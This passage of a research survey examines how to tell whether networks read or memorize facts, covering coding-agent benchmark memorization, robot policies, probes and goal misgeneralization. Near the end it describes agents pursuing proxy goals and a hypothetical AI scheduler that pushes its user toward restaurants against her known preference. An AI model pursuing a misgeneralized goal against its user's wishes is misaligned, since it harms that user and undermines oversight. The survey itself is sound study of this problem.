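The agents could both remember the repository and read it. A robot arm that reaches for an object's old location may close its gripper on nothing and carry on, but a coding agent that tries to open a missing file gets an error message and can start searching.

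### The same changes on newer tasks

The changes may simply have made the tasks harder. To check this, Chen and colleagues applied all four changes to 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release, so the model could not have memorized the fixes. This is like testing a driving network on streets outside its training area. If the changes make tasks harder in general, they should make these harder too.

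| GPT-5.4-mini | SWE-bench Verified | Newer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved, percent | 46.8 to 35.6 | 17.3 to 17.3 |
| Actions per task | 11.3 to 19.8 | 15.8 to 17.1 |
| Input tokens per task, thousands | 66 to 234 | 144 to 175 |

Success on the newer tasks stayed at 17.3 percent, which is only 19 of 110 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4-mini lost about a quarter of its successes. A loss of a quarter here would be four or five tasks, and chance could easily hide a difference of that size. It is unlikely, though, that the changes lowered success on the newer tasks by 11 points as well, since that would have left only about seven successes.

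The two sets of tasks differ more clearly in how much extra work the agent did after the changes. The number of actions rose by 76 percent on SWE-bench Verified and 8 percent on the newer tasks, while the amount of text the model read rose by 255 percent and 22 percent, respectively. Before the changes, the agent had also needed fewer actions on SWE-bench Verified than on the newer tasks. Familiarity would explain both differences, but the newer tasks are also harder, which could partly explain why they took more actions before the changes.

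### What else renaming removes

Renaming removes information about what the code does, as well as a cue for memory. A programmer who has never seen Django can guess that a class called QuerySet has something to do with queries, but the new name, LedgerSuite, misleadingly suggests accounting. The translation program could also have caused trouble, for instance when an agent searched for part of a name.

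These problems should also have affected the newer tasks, where the agent needed only 8 percent more actions. If the names in those tasks were as informative as the names in SWE-bench Verified, the loss of meaning explains only a small part of the extra work on SWE-bench Verified. That assumption could be wrong, because the two sets contain different bugs and mostly different projects. GPT-5.4-mini also solved so few of the newer tasks that those may have been the easy ones, where the bug report points almost directly to the fault and names hardly matter.

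A new task can also come from an old project, so the model may know the files even though it can't have seen the fix. Chen and colleagues report that costs rose more in long-established, widely used repositories, which suggests that knowing the project saves an agent work even when it has never seen the bug. The newer tasks therefore rule out memory of the fix but not memory of the repository, and renaming could have interfered with memory of the repository in both sets of tasks.

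Loss of meaning is therefore unlikely to explain most of the effect, but the control doesn't rule it out and covers only one model. A more direct test would replace each name with an equally informative one, such as SearchResults for QuerySet. This should hurt agents nearly as much as LedgerSuite does if they rely on remembered names, but hardly hurt them if they rely on what the names mean.

The smaller losses from reordering and rewriting are weaker evidence of memorization. Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, made similar changes, such as swapping the branches of conditionals, renaming local variables and adding code that never runs, but did not rename files or public functions. They tested four models on 54 tasks, with 20 runs on the original code of each task and 20 on different rewritten versions.

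About half the tasks came from SWE-bench Verified and half from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark on which OpenAI found recall to be much rarer. If rewriting mainly disrupted memory, it should have lowered scores more on SWE-bench Verified. With the agent software that Chen and colleagues used, the average loss was 1.3 points on SWE-bench Verified and 1.9 on SWE-bench Pro. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 1.8 points on SWE-bench Verified and 6.7 on SWE-bench Pro, though three tasks caused about two thirds of the larger loss.

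The agents' transcripts suggest another cause. Some rewritten versions contained unused text with words from the bug report, and in one case this text misled Claude Opus 4.5 when it searched for those words. Rewritten code can evidently hinder even an agent that remembers nothing about the project.

### Stronger models

The models in the renaming experiment were small or, like GPT-5.1, no longer current. Stronger models could depend less on memory because they are better at exploring. DeepSeek-v4-Flash explored the most of the three models in the table and lost the fewest points. The same happened when Chen and colleagues asked 144 questions about the code of three other projects. With all four changes, GPT-5.4-mini's average score fell from 70.4 to 65.7. DeepSeek-v4-Flash's score fell only from 73.0 to 72.4, but the model needed 43 percent more actions.

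Stronger models may also memorize more. In the test where Liang and colleagues showed models the lines before each change, Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced an exact match on 12.1 percent of tasks and Claude 4 Opus on 31.6 percent.

Claude Mythos Preview solved 93.9 percent of SWE-bench Verified in April 2026, compared with 80.8 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. To test whether memorization explained the improvement, Anthropic estimated how likely each solution was to be memorized, then removed every problem where the estimate for any compared model exceeded a threshold. The main threshold removed 8 to 15 percent of the problems in each version of the benchmark and reduced Mythos Preview's lead by at most 3.5 points. Anthropic concluded that memorization does not explain the improvement, though the results were consistent with the model having memorized some of the harder fixes.

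This is good evidence that the newer model's lead is real, but weaker evidence about how either model finds the fault. Renaming could detect an agent that remembers which file to open and then writes its own repair, which a check for memorized solutions can miss. It could also detect an advantage that both models share, which a comparison between them can't detect.

Newer models still reproduce public code, even when a task doesn't call for it. *E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models to write entire programs from descriptions of real public projects, starting with an empty folder and no internet access. It then measured the share of 12-token sequences in each model's code that also appeared in the original project. That share exceeded half on 30 of 186 tasks for Claude Fable 5, 25 for Claude Opus 5 and 24 for Claude Opus 4.8. In some cases it reached 98 percent. Eight of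 the other models never exceeded half on any task.

This overlap made little difference to success. Claude Fable 5 scored 0.6 points lower on the tasks with high overlap than on the rest, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 5.3 points higher and Claude Opus 5 scored 9.6 points higher. Each model had only 24 to 30 high-overlap tasks, so even the largest difference could be chance. Memory could also help less here than on SWE-bench Verified, because Ding and colleagues wrote new tests for every task and included every behaviour they tested in the task description, so a model could succeed by reading it.

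## How to test whether a network reads or remembers

To test whether a network reads a fact or remembers it, researchers can change the fact, remove the network's observation of it, run the network in unfamiliar environments, or examine its internal activity. These tests measure different things, and each can be misleading on its own.

### Changing the fact

A *counterfactual test* changes one fact, keeps the rest, and checks whether the output changes to match. When engineers raise the warehouse shelf, the only positive evidence that the network memorized the shelf's height is that it still lifts the box to the old height. A dropped box shows that the change caused a problem, but not why. In the test by Zhou and colleagues, the arm reached for the missing salad dressing, which is clear evidence of memorization.

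An output can also change without following the fact. Every object in LIBERO has the same mass throughout training, so mass is a constant. Xu (2026), in *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle*, made containers heavier and gave six robot policies a sign of the change. For a milk carton, the mass rose from 31.7 to 308.9 grams and "the milk" in the instruction became "the full carton of milk". Open containers visibly held coffee or soup. People lift heavier objects more slowly, so Xu compared the movements just after the grasp:

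R = average difference between original and changed runs / average difference between runs of the same kind

An R of 1 means that the change affected the movement no more than repeating the run did. Most of the policies had an R close to 1. SmolVLA had an R of 1.38 for full containers and lifted them more slowly, as if it had read the mass. But it also lifted more slowly, with an R of 1.40, when Xu changed the wording to "the carton of milk" without changing the mass. Two other policies reacted to visible contents by lifting faster. None of the six policies adjusted correctly to the mass.

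### Measuring how much a network reads

When the fact is a quantity, testing several values makes it possible to measure how far the output follows. For each trial, work out the *implied value*, which is the value of the fact that would have made the output correct. Then plot the implied values against the true ones and fit a straight line:

slope = change in implied value / change in true value

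The slope is 1 for a network that reads the fact and 0 for one that has stored it. The table gives made-up results for three robots that trained with the shelf at one metre.

| True shelf height | Robot A lifts to | Robot B lifts to | Robot C lifts to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 m | 0.80 m | 1.00 m | 0.94 m |
| 1.0 m | 1.00 m | 1.00 m | 1.00 m |
| 1.2 m | 1.20 m | 1.00 m | 1.06 m |
| 1.4 m | 1.40 m | 1.00 m | 1.12 m |

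Robot A has a slope of 1 and robot B a slope of 0. Robot C's height rises by 0.18 metres while the shelf rises by 0.6, so its slope is 0.3. Its output is 30 percent of the true height plus 70 percent of the stored one.

The line should also pass through the training value. If the shelf was one metre high in training, a robot that always lifts to half a metre also has a slope of 0, but it hasn't stored the shelf's height, so something else must be wrong.

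To detect whether a robot is remembering a shelf's height instead of observing it, a tester has to move the shelf within a single warehouse. If the robot has memorized one height per warehouse, a plot of the height it uses against the true height would have a slope of 1 across the familiar warehouses but 0 within any one of them.

Psychologists use the same measure for people, whose estimates of a duration or a size tend to drift towards the average of what they have seen. *Individual beliefs about temporal continuity explain variation of perceptual biases*, a study of how people reproduce time intervals, defines this central tendency as 1 minus the slope. Some drift is sensible when the observation is noisy. *Past visual experiences weigh in on body size estimation* gives the ideal weight for a prior expectation, which implies

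best slope = (variance of the fact) / (variance of the fact + variance of the measurement error)

If the shelf's height varies by about 2 centimetres in training and the camera's error is about 4 centimetres, the best slope is 4 / (4 + 16), or 0.2. A network with this slope makes the smallest possible errors in training, but it would lift the box to only 1.2 metres if the shelf moved to 2 metres.

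The same average slope can come from a blend, where the network's output falls between the remembered value and the observed one, or from a mixture, where it follows the remembered value in some runs and the observed one in others. Suppose someone moves a mug by 20 centimetres, and a robot arm reaches for the new place in three runs and the old place in seven. The average reach moves by 6 centimetres, giving a slope of 0.3, but no single reach moved by that amount. Plotting the individual runs distinguishes the two cases, because a blend produces one cluster of outputs and a mixture produces two. The depth network that van Dijk and de Croon tested blended the stored camera pitch with the true one in many images. The robot policy π0.5 showed a mixture in the swap test by Zhang and colleagues, reaching the moved object in some runs but usually going to the old place.

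### Unfamiliar scenes and harder tasks

Changing one fact can accidentally alter something else that matters, which *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) calls a *fat-hand intervention*. Even a change that alters only that fact can produce a scene unlike anything in training, and the network may fail only because the scene is unfamiliar. One remedy is to add a control change that is just as unfamiliar but leaves the fact the same. Xu's rewording was such a control for the instruction, and repainting the shelf without moving it would be one for the warehouse.

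Another remedy is to test the network in situations that are unusual but possible under the normal rules. Witty, Lee and colleagues did this in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), using *Amidar*, an Atari game in which the player earns points by travelling along every segment of a grid while avoiding five enemies. They let a trained agent play for 100 to 900 steps, made 10 or 20 random moves, and returned control to it. They also had it take over games that people or other agents had begun. An agent that depends on one familiar sequence of play should do badly in these states, even though the rules and graphics are normal.

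For comparison, Witty and colleagues created states that can't arise in play, by filling in segments before the start or moving the player's starting position. In one example, filling in a single segment cut the agent's reward about tenfold, even though it left the agent with less to do. The network overestimated the reward to come in both possible and impossible states, but in the impossible ones its overestimates were larger and its games shorter. There it mostly stood still, and the game often ended before it had completed a segment.

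An agent that stands still has failed, but that isn't direct evidence that it memorized a route. The network's internal activity in these states was also especially unlike its activity in training, which suggests that unfamiliarity caused much of the failure. The possible states are a fairer test of whether an agent depends on a familiar sequence. Agents that had begun each training game with 50 random moves earned almost twice as much when they took over games from people.

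A low score can also mean that the changed task is harder. To check this, Witty and colleagues trained new agents on each altered version of the game. The new agents earned 77 percent of the normal reward with filled segments and 90 percent with random starting positions, so difficulty can't explain why the original agent did so badly in those two versions. But agents trained with some of the enemies removed earned only 14 percent, so a low score in that version would be weak evidence of memorization.

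### Blind baselines

A *blind baseline* is the score that a network gets without the observation it is supposed to need. Researchers can blank the input of a finished network or train a new network that never receives it. The new network shows how well the task can be done without the observation, but not whether the original network uses it. Blanking the input tests the original network directly, but that network may fail just because a blank input is unlike its training data.

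Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018), in *Shifting the Baseline*, trained agents to follow written directions through simulated houses built from photographs of real ones. Some agents were blind and received only the directions, their own previous move and a list of available moves. When training kept the agents on the correct route, the blind agents succeeded 22.1 percent of the time in houses they had never visited, compared with 19.6 percent for agents that could also see. When training let the agents make their own mistakes, the sighted agents succeeded 21.8 percent of the time and the blind agents 13.9 percent. The sighted agents' lower score in the first comparison therefore reflected how they had been trained, and did not show that vision was useless for the task.

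Thomason and colleagues also tested questions about simulated houses. A network given only the question answered 48.8 percent correctly, compared with 64.0 percent for one also given images. Guessing was easy because, for example, grey was the correct answer to half of the questions about a bathtub's colour. In another dataset, whose creators had randomized the scenes to prevent such guesses, the question-only network did no better than always giving the most common answer.

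High blind performance shows that a network didn't need the observation, but not that it ignores the observation when it has it. Similarly, removing decisions from the Atari state machines did not show that the original networks ignored the screen. For example, in *Answering Without Arriving*, Garg, Pandey and colleagues (2026) asked a vision-language model to walk through a simulated house to a target and then answer questions about the correct route. The model moved about a metre on average and never reached the target in 200 attempts, yet it answered 45.5 percent of the questions correctly. Without images, but with the name of the target's room, the same model scored 45.4 percent.

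The images changed many of the model's answers, but the gains and losses cancelled out, leaving the totals equal. On questions about whether an object was present, the model scored 57.5 percent without images and 40.7 percent with the images it had collected. On questions about whether an object had dropped out of view, it scored 36.3 percent without images and 61.8 percent with them. When Garg and colleagues gave the model images from the correct route, its total rose to 57.4 percent. Some of that gain may have come from the number of images rather than their content. For questions about how many rooms the route had passed through, counting the images gave the right answer 59.5 percent of the time.

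Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, removed the images from six popular benchmarks and found that four leading models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, kept 70 to 80 percent of their usual accuracy on average. Guessing explains part of this. A model that normally scores 60 percent on questions with four options would keep 42 percent of its accuracy by choosing at random. GPT-5.1 did markedly worse when the researchers told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess, so testing without images using such a prompt can underestimate how much a model can answer from text and memory.

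Blanking an input has the most effect when nothing else supplies the same information. In *Let It Be Simple* (2026), deleting the instruction from a robot policy reduced its success rate to 8.8 percent in LIBERO's Goal suite, where every task has the same scene, but caused no such collapse in the other suites. *Vision-TL-Action* (2026) tested a network that plans movements from images. Blanking the images lowered its success rate with a robot arm from 65.6 to 23.4 percent. But removing the map view made little difference in a maze that never changed, and the paper suggests that the network had learned the layout in training.

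Replacing an image can reveal more than blanking it. *LA4VLA* (2026) tried both on a robot policy. With the image removed, the policy's movements became scattered, which shows only that it needed an image. When the image was replaced with one that had gone with the opposite movement in training, the policy tended to follow the image and disregard the instruction, which shows that it was using the image to choose a movement.

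### Unfamiliar places and dates

A blind agent can navigate well without having memorized the place. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents that received only the goal's coordinates and their own position and heading. These agents reached the goal in 95.1 percent of attempts in houses they had never visited, by following walls and noticing when a move had failed. Another blind agent, trained in a single house with the same coordinates every time, memorized the shortest paths. It succeeded in every attempt in that house and failed in every attempt elsewhere. Both kinds of agent did well, and only testing in unfamiliar houses showed which kind had memorized its surroundings.

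Comparing scores on training and held-out sets reveals little unless the two sets differ enough and the training set is varied enough. In simulated control tasks, the random seed often determines the starting situation, so Zhang, Ballas and Pineau used different seeds for training and testing (*A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, 2018). About ten training seeds were enough for an agent to learn to swing up a jointed pendulum from new starting positions, and five for it to learn to throw a ball into a box. When they added four more boxes and told the agent which one to aim for, even 100 seeds left a gap between training and test scores.

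The new places may also be harder, so the comparison needs a control without the memory being tested, such as the driving network that received only the car's own motion or the coding tasks newer than the model. Asadi and colleagues also relied on a model's age. They took a small text-only model a year older than a set of chest X-ray questions, trained it on the benchmark's public training questions without the images, and tested it on held-out ones. It beat the leading models and scored over 10 percent higher than radiologists on average. The original model could not have seen the test questions, so the trained model's high score most likely came from patterns shared by the training and test questions.

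Testing a network in places it wasn't trained on can't show whether it has memorized a fact that is the same everywhere. For example, a depth network that has memorized its camera's height will do well in a new city if the camera is still at that height.

### Attention and saliency maps

A *saliency map* highlights the parts of an image that most affect a network's output when altered slightly. Such a map can suggest that a network reads a fact, but a researcher needs further experiments to confirm it. In 11 papers, Atrey and colleagues found 46 claims about the behaviour of game-playing agents that were based on saliency maps. Only three of these claims had further experimental support.

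Atrey and colleagues then tested some plausible claims by changing the games. In *Breakout*, players can score well by tunneling through the wall of bricks and sending the ball through the gap. A map from a trained agent highlighted the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. But when they moved the bricks sideways or mirrored the whole scene, the tunnel was not highlighted in the same way. The highlighting depended on where the tunnel was, so it couldn't support a claim about tunnels in general.

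In *Amidar*, saliency maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player. The agent might have used the score as a clock to look up its next move. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, reset it, randomized it or made it count down. These changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, which shows that the score mattered. The maps stayed much the same, so they gave almost no indication of how much a given change would matter. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses with experiments.

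Attention weights have a similar weakness. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) found that the deeper layers of vision-language models attend more to the relevant part of an image than to the rest, whether or not the answer is right. In one case from Vo and colleagues, a model attended strongly to all five rings of an altered Audi logo and still answered four.

### Why a decodable fact may go unused

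Researchers usually test whether a fact is decodable by training a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts the fact from the network's internal activity. A probe can succeed even when the network does not use the fact.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this by holding tense constant during training. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentence pairs, so tense could not help with the task. A probe could still tell past from present in one network's activity with 82.8 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The probe's accuracy was 82.9 percent on the same kind of network trained on mixed tenses.

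Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which were pretrained on other text. In a separate comparison, starting from random word vectors lowered the probe's accuracy from 82.5 to 61.4 percent. The remaining accuracy suggests that networks also retain some properties of their input by accident. A robot policy built on a vision-language model could similarly inherit information about an object's position without ever learning to act on it.

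A fact can also be present at a stage where it no longer affects the answer. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count black shapes. In its final layers, a probe could recover the count from the tokens covering the shapes with over 90 percent accuracy. But replacing these tokens with ones from an image with a different count did not change the answer, probably because the network had already gathered the information it needed into a separate summary token. In the middle layers, the same replacement could change the answer from one to two even though the count was much less decodable there, so a weak probe result doesn't show that information is unused.

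A probe sometimes detects a different property from the one it is meant to detect. If the soup is always at place A in the training scenes, a probe for "object at A" may only detect soup. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) shows that a probe can give a positive result for an absent property if a correlated one is present. For robot policies, *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) avoids one such correlation by moving the arm and the object independently before training the probes.

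Xu's experiment combines a probe with a test of behaviour. Xu could decode mass from all seven policies probed, though less well than an object's material or category, but the policies did not lift heavier objects appropriately. Xu probed the policies before their training on LIBERO and tested their lifting afterwards, so some of the information may have been lost in between.

To show that a network uses a fact, researchers have to change its internal activity and observe the output. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removes a property from the activity and measures the effect on the task. Other examples are swapping the cheese channels in the maze network and blocking the instruction paths in π0.5. Removing or replacing activity can confound the results by disturbing other information and putting the network in a state it would never normally reach. An equally large change to unrelated activity is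 a helpful control.

### An order for the tests

The following order starts with the cheapest test and ends with those that can establish the most.

1. Blank or replace the observation in the existing tests. If the score barely falls, a high score on those tests is no evidence that the network reads the fact.
2. Sort the existing test cases by whether the training data covered the same place, level or date, and include a control that can't recognize them. A gap that the control doesn't share is evidence of a lookup. If there are too few unfamiliar cases, collect more or retrain on a different split.
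3. Change the fact itself to several values within a familiar setting. Calculate the slope, plot every run, and add a control change that leaves the fact alone. If the network breaks down, train another one on the altered task to see whether it is simply harder. An output that stays at the old value while the controls cause no trouble is the strongest behavioural evidence of storage.
4. Use probes, attention and saliency maps to find where the network might represent the fact, then alter that activity while the true value differs from the stored one. This takes the most work, but it can distinguish a network that lacks the current value from one like π0.5, which has the information and usually acts on its memory.

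## How stored facts relate to goal misgeneralization

The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin had stored a fact about its training levels, and it is also a standard example of goal misgeneralization. Stored facts and goal misgeneralization often occur together, but either can occur without the other. A network has misgeneralized a goal when it acts competently in a new situation but seems to aim at the wrong thing. That is a matter of behavior, whereas whether a network has stored a fact depends on where its information comes from.

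### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by comparing two explanations of a policy's behaviour. In one, the policy is an *agent* that chooses its moves to earn some reward, perhaps not the one used in training. In the other, it is a *device*, a rule that turns observations into moves without pursuing a goal. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little of the intended reward in a new environment and the agent explanation fits its behaviour better than the device explanation.

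To make this exact, let τ be the path that the policy takes. Its probability under each explanation is a weighted average, which they call a mixture:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R), summed over reward functions R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d), summed over devices d

Here p(τ | R) is the probability that an agent pursuing R would take path τ, and p(τ | d) is the probability that device d would. The weights η express how plausible each reward function or device is before anyone sees the behaviour. The definition requires that the test reward is low and that p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ) on average over the policy's paths.

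Langosco and colleagues calculated both mixtures for paths on a 20-by-20 grid. They produced the paths with four simple rules instead of trained networks. Each possible reward was for reaching one accessible square, and each device could see only the square ahead of it. The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better fit.

| Rule | Agent mixture | Device mixture |
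|---|---|---|
| Go to the goal, which is where it was in training | 5.7 | 20.8 |
| Go to the goal's old place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 |
| Move at random, but follow a memorized path on meeting it | 72 | 69 |
| Go to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 |

A policy that goes to the goal's old location has stored a position. The calculated probability that this policy is an agent is close to 1, so its behavior counts as goal misgeneralization. A policy that can only repeat one path has stored even more about its training, but the probability that it is an agent is only about 7 percent. Its behavior counts as a *capability failure*, which means it does nothing competent in the new situation.

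The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, and it is hard to judge in advance how plausible each goal is. Langosco and colleagues therefore looked for a plausible goal that would explain what the agents did in CoinRun and the other games.

### One without the other

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives two conditions that are necessary for goal misgeneralization but don't guarantee it. Training has to be varied enough to teach robust skills, and there has to be a *proxy*, another reward that correlates with the intended one during training but diverges from it later.

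An Atari game that never varies does not meet the variety condition. An agent can play it by storing a fixed sequence of moves, but if a delay throws the sequence off, the remaining moves needn't serve any goal. CoinRun meets both conditions because its levels varied enough to teach the agent to get past obstacles, and moving right was a perfect proxy for reaching the coin.

Goal misgeneralization can also occur without a stored location. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in another maze, where the reward was a yellow diagonal line in a random place, and then tested it in mazes with a red line and a yellow gem, also in random places. The agent went for the gem in 89 percent of 102 runs, excluding runs where it had to pass through the line to reach the gem. Because the gem's position was random, the agent had to find it in the image and could not have relied on a stored position. The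 reward in training was always both yellow and a line, so the agent had no way to learn which feature mattered, and its preference for the gem is a failure only if the designers wanted it to seek lines.

In a keys-and-chests game, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many keys it was carrying.

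The agent found the keys by looking, so it had not stored their locations either. But in a broader sense, it may have stored the fact that keys are scarce, which was true in every training maze. As long as keys were scarce, collecting every one was a good policy.

### Constants that are not places

Shah and colleagues use a broader definition, which applies to any learning system and doesn't require the network to represent a goal internally. They say goal misgeneralization occurs when a network is capable of the intended task in a new situation, but its behaviour fits a different goal. They provisionally count a network as capable if it needs only a little tuning to do the task well, relative to learning from scratch. The robot policy π0.5 fits this definition better than π0, because π0.5 can locate a moved object but usually reaches for the object's old place, while π0 showed no sign of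 being able to locate it.

Several of their examples involve a constant other than a location:

- An agent collects apples while monsters chase it, and can pick up shields for protection. Its training games lasted 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present. In games of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters but went on collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on games of 100 steps, which included times without monsters, didn't have this problem.
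- An agent learns to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following a partner that knows the order. When the partner visits them in the wrong order, the agent still follows and does far worse than it would by moving at random. Its observations include the penalties it receives, so it could in principle work out that the partner is wrong.
- An agent earns rewards for chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more are standing. While it was still clumsy, there were always plenty of trees. Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly all of them and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing.

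"Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals" also describes a test in which the language model Gopher was prompted with ten worked sums, each with two unknown numbers that the model had to ask about. Gopher then handled sums with one or three unknowns correctly, but when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it first asked, "What's 6?" This fits the paper's definition of goal misgeneralization, although the weights did not have to store the fact that every sum had unknowns, because the prompt contained it.

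Goal misgeneralization may also occur in networks that take no actions. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that receive a picture of a maze and draw the route from start to finish. The training mazes had no loops, so each had only one route. One network, DT-Net, trained only on mazes 9 squares wide but solved every loop-free test maze up to 99 squares wide.

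In mazes with loops, DT-Net left the loops in its answer. So does dead-end filling, a method that blocks off dead ends until none are left. Across 143,000 mazes, many with loops, DT-Net's output matched that of dead-end filling 98.8 percent of the time, including when both were wrong. The network seems to have learned to remove dead ends competently, which is the same as finding the route when a maze has no loops.

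The start had also always been at a dead end in training. When the start could be anywhere, DT-Net's accuracy on small mazes fell from 100 to 72 percent. Dead-end filling would still have worked, and Knutson and colleagues found no pattern in the errors. This looks more like a capability failure than goal misgeneralization, so one network can fail in different ways when different constants from its training change.

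They also trained new networks on mazes where each wall had a 1 percent chance of being removed. A 9-by-9 maze has 16 removable walls, so about 15 percent of the mazes (1 − 0.99¹⁶) would have had a loop. Training on these mazes greatly improved DT-Net's overall accuracy but made it worse at solving mazes larger than those in training.

### Wrong goal or wrong belief

When the mouse runs to an empty corner, one can say that it wants to be in the corner, or that it wants the cheese and wrongly believes the cheese is there. To see why its moves may not settle the question, suppose it chooses the square x with the highest expected value:

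value of x = Σ b(y) · r(x, y), summed over squares y

Here b(y) is the probability the mouse assigns to the cheese being at y, and r(x, y) is how much it values reaching x if the cheese is at y. If the mouse wants the corner, r is 1 when x is the corner and 0 otherwise, whatever it believes. If it wants the cheese but is always certain that the cheese is in the corner, r is 1 when x = y and 0 otherwise, and b is 1 for the corner. In both cases the corner has a value of 1 and every other square 0, so the two mice make the same moves in every maze.

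*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that behaviour in training may not reveal what an agent believes, even when its goal is known. In the paper's example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, which help 40 and 60 percent of patients in training. It then has to treat patients who take another drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two causal models fit everything the system could have learned in training, but they make different predictions about the new patients. In one model, the first treatment would help 20 percent of them and the second 80 percent, while in the other, the first would help 80 percent and the second 40 percent. An observer who doesn't know which model the system has learned can't predict which treatment it will choose.

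Seeing the system act in several altered environments narrows the possibilities. But if the system might also be pursuing an unknown proxy, its past behaviour rules nothing out without an assumption about how the proxy relates to the real goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that behavioural experiments can in principle identify a goal, but only under strong assumptions. One is that the agent generalizes perfectly to new environments, which an agent with an outdated stored fact fails to do.

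An experiment that separates the two explanations has to change the mouse's belief without changing its goal. For example, it could let the mouse reach the empty corner. If the mouse wants cheese and can learn from what it sees, it should start searching elsewhere, and if it wants the corner, it should stay. This test wouldn't work on the maze network, which has no memory and so can't take into account that it has already checked the corner.

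Another option is to look for the belief inside the network. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) does this for language models, combining probes for beliefs with methods that infer goals from actions. But different parts of a network may be inconsistent with each other. In CoinRun, the critic's estimate of future reward peaked at the wall, while the part that chose the moves kept the agent moving through it, so it would be hard to say which part held the agent's belief about the coin.

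Experiments on the maze network are consistent with both explanations. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals depending on the context. The mouse was more likely to go to the cheese when the cheese was near the corner. That could be because a different goal is active there, or because the mouse strongly expects the cheese to be near the corner and gives less weight to signs that it isn't.

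Their edits to the network's activity fit the belief explanation slightly better. Subtracting the change in activity that the cheese causes often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, but adding that change a second time did not make the mouse any keener to reach the cheese. If the signal indicates where the cheese is, repeating it should add nothing. But a desire for cheese that was already at its maximum would give the same result.

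The mouse was less likely to go to the cheese when the cheese was further from the square where the paths separated, which fits the goal explanation better. Someone choosing between two desirable places might well prefer the nearer one. It is less clear why distance should affect a belief about where the cheese is, since the network sees the whole maze from above. In a network this simple, "goal" and "belief" may be two names for the effect of the same weights.

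### What the distinction means for risk and repair

Better information should improve the behavior of an agent with a false belief, but it could help an agent with a wrong goal pursue that goal more effectively. Langosco and colleagues argue that this makes goal misgeneralization potentially more dangerous than incompetence, which can only cause accidents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) also describes the CoinRun agent as having learned the goal of reaching the end of the level, and uses it as an example of how an AI system could become dangerous even if its reward is correct.

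*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that no known case comes close to a failure that would cause a catastrophe. It points out that any current language model could explain why collecting keys and ignoring chests is a mistake. But a system that can explain a mistake may still make it. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI scheduler that learned to book restaurants before the pandemic. It has the information that its user now prefers video calls, but still tries to persuade her to go to a restaurant. This scenario is hypothetical, and the game agents are weak evidence for it, because a stored direction or position is enough to explain much of their behavior and none of the experiments tested whether they would resist correction.

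During training, the remedy is the same whether the network has memorized a fact or learned the wrong goal. Moving the cheese around penalizes a mouse that runs to the corner in either case. After training, whether the network has the current information matters more. Increasing the image's influence helped π0.5 reach moved objects but did almost nothing for π0.

Correcting an agent's beliefs can also prevent behaviour that makes it seem to have a wrong goal. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses agents that propose their own targets and estimate whether they can reach them. It argues that more accurate estimates reduce both capability failures and goal misgeneralization, because the agent is less likely to favour a bad target.

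### When revealing levels are rare

A level distinguishes a goal from its proxy if pursuing the proxy there earns less reward than pursuing the goal. If such levels are rare in training, the proxy can earn more on average than an imperfect attempt at the goal. Suppose reaching the cheese earns 1 point. One mouse looks for the cheese but fails to reach it 2 percent of the time, wherever it is. Another goes to the corner in every level and always gets there. The table shows their average rewards as the share of levels with the cheese outside the corner changes.

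| Share of revealing levels | Mouse that looks | Mouse that goes to the corner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.98 | 0.999 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 2% | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| 95% | 0.98 | 0.05 |

If fewer than 2 percent of the training levels are revealing, choosing the mouse with the higher average reward selects the one that goes to the corner. If 95 percent of levels in deployment are revealing, that mouse's average reward falls to 0.05. Choosing the mouse with the lower worst-case regret, meaning its largest shortfall from the best possible reward, avoids this. The worst-case regret is 1 for the mouse that goes to the corner and 0.02 for the mouse that looks, so this method selects the mouse that looks however rare the revealing levels are, as long as they can occur.

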